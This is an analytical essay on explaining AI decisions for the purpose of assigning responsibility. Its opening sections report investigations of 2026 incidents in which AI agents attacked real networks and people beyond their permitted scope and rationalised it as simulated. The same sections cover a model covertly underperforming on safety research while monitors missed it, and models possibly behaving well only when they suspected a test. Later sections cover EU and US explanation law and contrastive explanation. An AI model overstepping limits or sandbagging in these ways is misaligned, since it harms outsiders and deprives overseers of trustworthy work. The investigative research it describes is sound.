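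### Re-running the incidents with the evidence changed

Experiments provided most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's diagnosis. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, altered something in it, let the model continue many times and counted how often it took the harmful step. Investigators can fairly easily rerun a model from a point before the harmful step, which they can't do with a human suspect.

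The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence. They showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So the model was able to recognise the evidence, but something about the situation had biased its judgement.

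The researchers then inserted stronger evidence that the network was real just before Mythos 5 committed itself to its most harmful plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. If a mistaken belief had been driving its behaviour, correcting the belief should have made more difference. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

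A reminder of the permitted scope worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps came after it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had written openly that its target was a real company. When given added proof that the company was real, the model still acted against it in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently assumed that it had permission, so clearer instructions might well have prevented the incident.

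Re-running also undercut the encouraging result from July. When the researchers restarted the research model at the point where it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic points out that the model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

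These experiments have their own weaknesses. Another model has to simulate the outside world's replies, and the model under study starts from a transcript in which it has already misbehaved. Other models also did most of the grading, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Looking inside the model, and at its training

Anthropic also inspected activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. One of its tools translates them into short English descriptions. Of 234 steps in which Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had a description suggesting that the environment was real, with no such doubt in the nearby text. A second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty than in comparable passages, 11.6% against 8.2%.

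Stronger results would have come close to showing that the model did not mean what it wrote. But the translating tool can invent things, and Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. It found a further hint in the model's answers to follow-up questions, where the tool described the model as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers claiming that no harm was possible. Anthropic concedes that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing out an argument for continuing. The diagnosis would have changed even without this evidence. Anthropic's researchers say they still trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because they have more experience interpreting them.

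The search for a cause in training revealed more about the company. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting around the obstacle. Training for the second left these out, partly because staff suspected they made the model lazy, and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

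Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In simulated scenarios graded from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, with 10 the worst, the released model averaged about 4.1 and a version trained on more such exercises averaged about 2.8. The company still found no single root cause. But for assigning responsibility, the choice between the two versions is the sort of decision the NTSB looked for at Uber. People made it with test results available, and they can state their reasons.

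### The British inquiry

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, in part because a human reviewer saw through the most serious attempt.

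In this case, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Its list of contributing factors is much like the NTSB's. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it admits it was slow to reassess the risk as models improved. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

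Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then resumed the task with a simulated internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic had found much the same in its own incident, where evidence affected what the model wrote more than what it did, and a direct instruction usually worked.

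To find out whether only one model did this, they tested eight in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or less. Two newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% and 0.3%. In Anthropic's simulations, the same two models took some severely harmful action in about a third of runs. The two groups counted different things and built different scenarios, so an investigator can't use either figure to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use.

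It is also unclear why the newer models did better. Anthropic thinks the cause is probably improved training. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Claude models more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs, so the newer models may have behaved well only because of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports this as an open disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. The AISI researchers could not settle it or confirm their other hypotheses about causes, partly because they lacked information about how the models were trained. They add that they could not have analysed the incident at all without the chains of thought.

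### Who investigates

The NTSB had not built the car, and it can subpoena evidence. In 2026 Anthropic investigated its own models, and AISI investigated a test it had designed. Both were candid about their mistakes, but each decided what to examine and what to publish.

Anthropic and AISI have both turned to METR for an outside review. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate inquiry, shows how such access can work in practice. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers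 know that evidence is missing. But they cannot check the reasoning, which someone using such a report in a dispute would need to do.

### When investigators cannot find the cause

Full access does not guarantee an answer. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

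OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It did not find the exact cause, and its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour. The company still established that the model was doing worse work without saying so, how large the effect was and roughly when it arose. That is enough to warn users and to choose where to look next.

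An investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would have to start further back. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

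Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. Nobody outside the military can yet tell whether a model selected the school, summarised an old file about it or had nothing to do with it. To find out, investigators could start with the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep, which would show what the officers asked the system, what it returned and what the officers did next.

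## What data protection, credit and AI law require an explanation to contain

Someone whose application a computer has rejected often has only a short letter to go on, without an investigator's power to demand logs and question engineers. Data protection, credit and AI laws give such people a right to learn more about the decision. The laws differ on who must explain, which decisions count and what an explanation must contain. Lawyers argued for almost nine years about whether the best known of them, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, contained a right to an explanation.

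### What the text of the GDPR provides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs what organisations may do with personal data. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

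Article 22 does not mention an explanation. If a controller makes automated decisions of this kind, Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell the people whose data it obtains, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and envisaged consequences for them. Article 15 lets people request the same information.

The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which says the safeguards for automated decisions should include a right to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

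### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with their paper *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the input features to the prediction, so that an applicant could find out which features mattered most, and they expected this to be difficult for neural networks.

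Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist...*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision, which correspond roughly to global and local explanations.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR required only a description of the system, not an explanation of individual decisions. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version has it only in the preamble, which suggests that the legislators kept it out of the binding text on purpose. A controller also has to provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", so the three gave it the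 same meaning, even though a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, published the same year, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 were enough to establish a right to explanation without the recital. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person who receives it, who is rarely a programmer, can understand it and use it to exercise their rights. They also thought that explaining a system could not, in practice, be separated from explaining its decisions. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who understands the system well enough and has the person's data can work out the specific decision.

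This last argument is convincing for a table of points like the one behind the Finnish loan refusal. It is weaker for a neural network, because a description complete enough to reproduce one decision would amount to the network's weights, which an applicant could not use. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still calls the right to an explanation controversial, although the EU's highest court had recognised one by then.

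### SCHUFA and the company that must explain

National courts refer disputed points of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a score that one company calculates and another acts on.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

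SCHUFA argued that only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. If so, SCHUFA would not have to provide the information that Article 15 requires for automated decisions. The lender might have to provide it but generally would not have it, so the applicant usually could not get it from either company.

The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, and the agency must provide the safeguards and the explanation.

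The judges needed to know how banks used the score, but not how SCHUFA calculated it, to decide who owed the explanation. An agency might not owe one if its customers weigh its score against much other evidence. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the Finnish applicant could have demanded an explanation directly from the service that scored him if the lender had relied heavily on its score.

### What the court required in Dun & Bradstreet

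The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm had already given CK some information, including a score and a statement that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough, but the firm disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

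CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the explanation did not fit the outcome. The score the firm disclosed to her indicated very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose the data it had used about CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex. It should also disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosure. If people with the same values had received different scores, the firm could not have used the formula it disclosed.

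The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The right covers both the system and the specific decision, so the distinction Wachter and her co-authors drew between the two no longer limits it. The judges reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. They used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and said the information is mainly meant to let people put their point of view and contest the decision. People can't do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

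The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough on its own, but the judges did not rule out disclosing it together with something CK could understand.

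The judges also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The firm might tell her, for instance, that she would have passed with her previous address. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it is the closest the judgment comes to recommending a method. But the judges left the decision to the Vienna court and did not hold that such a statement is always enough. They had also said that CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and a statement about her address would not tell her whether it had used her age or sex.

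### The gap between requiring accuracy and checking it

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) discusses whether an explanation must be faithful or may be a plausible approximation. It describes INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model sorts cases by legal merit and then writes reasons for its choice. The model may write good reasons that did not determine the category. EU law does not govern that system, but a European controller that sent its customers such text would need some evidence that the text matched what the model had done.

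It is less clear how the customer could find out. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU answered this question together with others and did not impose this requirement. It pointed out that people have a separate right to check the accuracy of their personal data. But accurate data do not prove that the explanation is correct, because CK could confirm her date of birth and still not know whether the firm had given it the same weight as everything else.

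The firm did have to give CK access to the credit profile it had actually produced for the phone company, and to explain any difference between that profile and the result it had disclosed to her. This helps someone who has spotted a contradiction, as CK had, but an explanation that is wrong yet consistent with the outcome is much harder to challenge.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret, which could have made checking an explanation even harder. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Even if the person sees only part of the material, someone outside the company can compare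 all of it with the explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that in a courtroom the right would apply to a "robot judge" but not to most systems courts use, which assist a human judge. One of their examples is OxRec, which Swedish authorities use to predict whether inmates will reoffend. A lawyer could argue that the SCHUFA ruling makes a risk score itself a decision if the judge draws strongly on it, but that ruling concerned a score sold to another company.

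Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide them when it bases a decision on output from certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including ones used in hiring, education, public benefits and the courts. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers systems that help people make decisions.

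An employer could describe the system's role without any interpretability output. Suppose software ranked 200 applicants and a recruiter read only the top 20. If the employer explained this, an applicant ranked 150th would know that no person had considered the application. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain, because the employer would have to find out why the software ranked the applicant so low. The Act does not specify how much detail the employer must give.

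The EU has postponed the Act's rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk category, so people will probably have to wait until then to make much use of it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), which argues that people need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, concludes from this that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring. Applicants for consumer credit have their own right to an explanation.

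### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. It must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

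The word "involves" makes this duty broader than the GDPR's, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The reference to risks is also new, and it is unclear what a lender should write about them. The lender could state how often the score is wrong for similar applicants, but it would have to take that figure from its records of past loans, because an explanation of a single score would not contain it.

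As Górski notes, Article 18(3) of the directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the Finnish company had to explain its refusal under these rules, a truthful explanation would not mention the applicant's income, so it would be strong evidence that the company had broken the law.

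### American adverse-action notices

The duty to give reasons is much older in US lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

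The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. It also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

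For scoring systems, the commentary accepts various ways of choosing the principal reasons and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The invented figures below, for a lender with a pass mark of 155, show that the two methods can produce different reasons.

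| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 60 | 85 |
| Income | 40 | 62 | 65 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 195 |

The applicant lost the most points on income when compared with people who only just passed (22, against 10 for payment history), but on payment history when compared with everyone (35, against 25 for income). A lender that gave one main reason could truthfully name either. The first comparison is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to pass next time, because it shows where people who barely passed did better.

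With a more complex model there may be no points to compare, and the lender has to calculate the contributions in some other way. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was not listed.

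The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars interpreted existing law, and the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. Lenders no longer have a clear statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from this requirement, but it would be hard to read such an excuse into a rule that requires them to disclose the factors actually scored.

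### What the duties demand of interpretability methods

An American notice must rank the factors behind a decision, while the explanation that the Luxembourg judges suggested would show how changing one factor affects the result. An interpretability method that supplies the first may not supply the second. In 2024, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and their co-authors derived requirements for explanation methods from European and German law, covering the GDPR, product safety and liability, and the duty of company directors to check that advice they rely on is plausible. They similarly concluded that each legal basis calls for different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them.

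They found the methods weakest on correctness, also called faithfulness, and on estimates of confidence. A director deciding whether to trust a recommendation would want to know how likely the explanation is to be wrong. So would an applicant who receives a list of factors, particularly if the second and third are so close that another run of the method might reverse them.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul identify the properties that explanation methods provide, match them with those that the AI Act's duties require, and rank the methods by their potential for compliance. They also observe that a legal explanation need not be fully personalised and may address an "average" patient or customer. That seems right for the choice of language, but a text written for the average customer could not have told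 CK which of her own data the credit firm had used.

### Which duties help to assign responsibility

Most of these explanations are for the person affected, usually to help them respond. CK could learn which data had counted against her, contest the assessment and get her phone contract without anyone finding out whether the credit firm had been careless. An applicant who reads "length of residence" on an American notice learns even less about the lender's conduct.

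The duties still identify someone who is answerable in Gardner and Duff's sense. After the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency can no longer refer an applicant to a lender that doesn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also recognised that people may need access to their data to sue for compensation, so an explanation given to a customer can become evidence in a claim.

An explanation is more useful as evidence when the law restricts the grounds for a decision. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. A lender that must name the factors it used has more trouble concealing a forbidden one. The European rule that credit assessments must rest on financial circumstances works similarly. Where the law lets a company refuse for almost any reason, even a perfectly accurate explanation may reveal nothing for which the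 company could be liable.

Other duties bear more directly on responsibility because they give information to someone who can check it and act on it. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with its principles, including accuracy and fairness. An authority can therefore ask a credit agency for evidence that its statistical methods are sound, which an explanation given to a customer would not normally contain.

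The AI Act also imposes duties between companies. As Górski explains, Articles 13 and 14 mainly concern the tools and knowledge that a provider must give a deployer to interpret the system's output. This information can help divide responsibility between them. If a provider warned that its hiring software was unreliable for people returning from a career break, an employer that used it to reject them anyway would struggle to blame the provider.

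## Contrastive explanation and the questions that responsibility asks

Under American credit law, a lender can sometimes truthfully name either income or payment history as the main reason for the same refusal, depending on which other applicants it compares the person with. Philosophers explain this with a general theory called contrastive explanation. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, and the right answer depends on the alternative.

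### Why this rather than that?

In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) points out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by its topic (the fact to be explained), its contrast class (the alternatives the questioner has in mind), and its relevance relation (which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or a mechanism).

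He borrows an example about a road death from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. A physician might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, but each imagines a different change to the circumstances. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what would have happened without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

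Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. According to his difference condition, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, gives the example of plants that do badly in front of his house and thrive behind it. The soil cannot explain this difference if it is the same in both places, but the light can if only the plants at the back get it steadily.

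This condition is stricter than the one David Lewis proposed in *Causal Explanation*, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lewis's example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects in *Making a Difference* that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain his choice. Similarly, Lewis's condition would let a lender cite a missed payment to explain why it refused one applicant and not another, even if both had missed one.

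### Do contrastive questions reduce to plain ones?

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why did P happen and Q not happen?" One might then explain P by itself and add that P ruled out Q. Lipton replies that this would make the choice of foil irrelevant, when it plainly matters. A race's high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, who runs badly at altitude, but not why he beat Williams, who runs well there. Besides, many facts don't rule out their foils. For example, a lender that approves one applicant can usually approve the next one as well.

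A more modest objection is that some why-questions have no foil. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel hold that people sometimes just want to know how a fact came about, and then the answer is an unbroken causal chain. The second-by-second timeline of the Tempe crash is such an explanation. But people who blame someone think that person should have acted differently, so questions about responsibility nearly always have a foil, even when nobody states it.

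Lipton admits that his account is unfinished. It leaves open what makes two events counterparts and how to explain a case where the fact and the foil differ in several ways. Two loan applicants may differ in hundreds of ways, so the second gap is a practical problem for anyone explaining a credit model.

### How people pick out "the" cause

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied a similar problem in the law. A fire set by an arsonist also needs oxygen, yet people call the arsonist the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. As Lipton summarises their view, people pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes, and what is abnormal depends on the setting. If a fire broke out in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, the oxygen would be the cause. A later act can also displace an earlier one as the cause. If A drops a lit cigarette in the bracken and B deliberately pours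 petrol on the dying flames, B, not A, caused the forest fire.

Psychologists have found that people choose causes in roughly this way. In one experiment, participants read about an accident caused by ice on the road. They thought the accident was best explained by someone deliberately spraying the road, less well by someone unintentionally putting water there, and least well by water from a storm. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to complete an "if only" sentence about a fatal collision. Those who imagined being the truck driver's family changed the truck driver's actions more often than those who imagined being the victim's family. The two sides in a dispute may therefore sincerely pick different causes from the same facts, which is a reason for caution.

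Lipton thinks Hart and Honoré rely too much on abnormality. Pollution is normal in a city, but it may still explain why a city dweller got lung disease and a farmer didn't. He also reinterprets their example of a famine in India, in which a peasant blames the drought and an international food agency blames the government for not storing food. Hart and Honoré say the two regard different things as abnormal. Lipton says the peasant is comparing this year with other years, while the agency is comparing India with other countries.

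He adds that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely. Suppose a driverless car takes a faster route and reaches a junction just as a cyclist falls in front of it. The car would have missed the cyclist on the slower route, so the choice of route passes the but-for test. But that choice did not make such an accident more likely, and few people would call it the cause.

### Miller's survey

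The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work to AI research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that people want contrastive explanations, expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got the same mark.

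Miller distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which is extracting and displaying the causes of a decision. Most methods at the time only attributed causes, and left users to work out which ones answered their question. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" seldom says what they expected instead, so the foil is often hard to identify. Taking the foil to be "not refused" doesn't help, because a full answer would then have to include every cause.

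Once the foil is known, though, the explanation can be much shorter. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of small creatures. We can explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" by saying that the creature has eight legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. If this carries over to neural networks, a court may be able to get a full answer to its question without a complete account of how the network works.

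Researchers have had some trouble formalizing these ideas. Miller proposed a formal definition of contrastive explanation, but *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) shows that it inherits counterintuitive results from an older definition, and offers two replacements.

Miller also describes Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure of causal responsibility. It equals 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. In the example of the three credit agencies, false reports gave an applicant 18 penalty points when 12 were enough for a refusal. Correcting one report leaves 12 points, and the refusal then depends on each of the other two. *N* is therefore 1, and each agency scores ½. The scores add up to 1½, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

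### One refusal with three foils

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate each applicant's chance of default. The lender approves anyone below 10%, sends anyone from 10% to 20% to a loan officer, and refuses the rest. In April, the network puts one applicant at 24% and the lender refuses her. She had missed three payments about three years earlier.

She may ask why the lender refused her application rather than approving it. An expert resubmits the application without the missed payments, and the estimate falls to 8%, so the missed payments made the difference between refusal and approval.

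Or she may ask why the lender refused her outright instead of referring her to a person. Until March, it referred everyone the network scored from 10% to 30%, but it then lowered the upper limit to save staff time. In February, the network would have given her the same 24% and a loan officer would have read her file. Her missed payments were already on file then, so they can't explain the difference. The new limit explains it, but nobody could find that limit by studying the network, because it is a separate rule. If she compared herself with someone the lender referred in April, the same limit would apply to both, so the explanation would have to come from their files.

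Finally, she may ask why the network rejected her when the lender's previous model, a simple scorecard that ignored missed payments more than two years old, would have approved her. Her file is the same in both cases, but the developers gave the network her full payment history, and it learned to count old missed payments against her. A further question is whether the developers had checked that missed payments that old still predict default.

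"You missed three payments" is a true statement about her in all three cases, but it fully answers only the first question.

### The foil each institution uses

A court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had met a legal standard. In a negligence claim, the foil is the result of reasonable care, and in many design-defect claims it is the result of a safer design. Buiten and colleagues similarly want explanations that let a claimant show how the system, or the conduct of its developers and deployers, falls short of the relevant standard. For the refused applicant, the most useful comparison in court is probably with the old scorecard, provided the scorecard was a reasonable alternative.

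An investigator usually compares a failure with normal operation. In Lipton's example, a car belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also keep the engine running, so a mechanic who removed one at random might only stop the car from running. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs the mechanic to the fault.

But normal operation is a poor foil when normal practice is dangerous. Uber's supervisors seldom checked the recordings of safety drivers, so the lack of supervision on the night of the Tempe crash was normal. The investigators could recognise it as a contributing factor only by comparing Uber with a better-run company, much as the food agency compared India with other countries.

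The person affected by a decision compares it with the favourable one they wanted. The judges of the EU Court of Justice had this comparison in mind when they suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result.

### Five requirements for an explanation

An explanation that is to help assign responsibility has to meet up to five requirements, depending on who needs it.

1. It must use the right foil. The experts in the Trivago case disagreed about the importance of price because their methods answered different questions. Whoever produces an explanation should therefore say what it compares the decision with.

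2. It must identify a cause in this case. A factor that often leads to refusals may have played no part in this one. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an event with itself in a world where it turned out differently, but that people normally have to settle for a similar event. With a model, an expert can get closer to the ideal by running it again on the same input with one thing changed. This does not work for the company's own decisions, which nobody can rerun.

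3. It must allow comparison with a norm. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* discusses milk that went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, but nobody would mention her. A plausible reason is that only Clover was expected to do it. Likewise, countless people failed to test a ship's obstacle detector in sun glare, and the manufacturer's failure matters because testing was its job.

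4. It must connect to a choice made by a person or organisation. People who learn that a victim died of poison in a meal look past the poison if someone put it there deliberately. A strange pattern in a network's weights is like the poison, in that a court will want to know who chose the training data, released the model or ignored a warning. The choice may also be a later one, as when a deployer switches off a provider's safeguards.

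5. It must be reliable enough to survive challenge. Miller notes that a system's explanation may aim to win a user's trust, and that a convincing story could then serve better than the true cause. A company defending a lawsuit has the same temptation. Lewis adds that an explanation is unsatisfactory, even if it happens to be true, when the person giving it had no good reason to believe it. An opposing expert will look for exactly this weakness.

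The institutions do not need all five to the same degree.

| Requirement | Court | Incident investigator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right foil | Reasonable care or a safer design | Normal operation, or a better-run organisation | The favourable decision |
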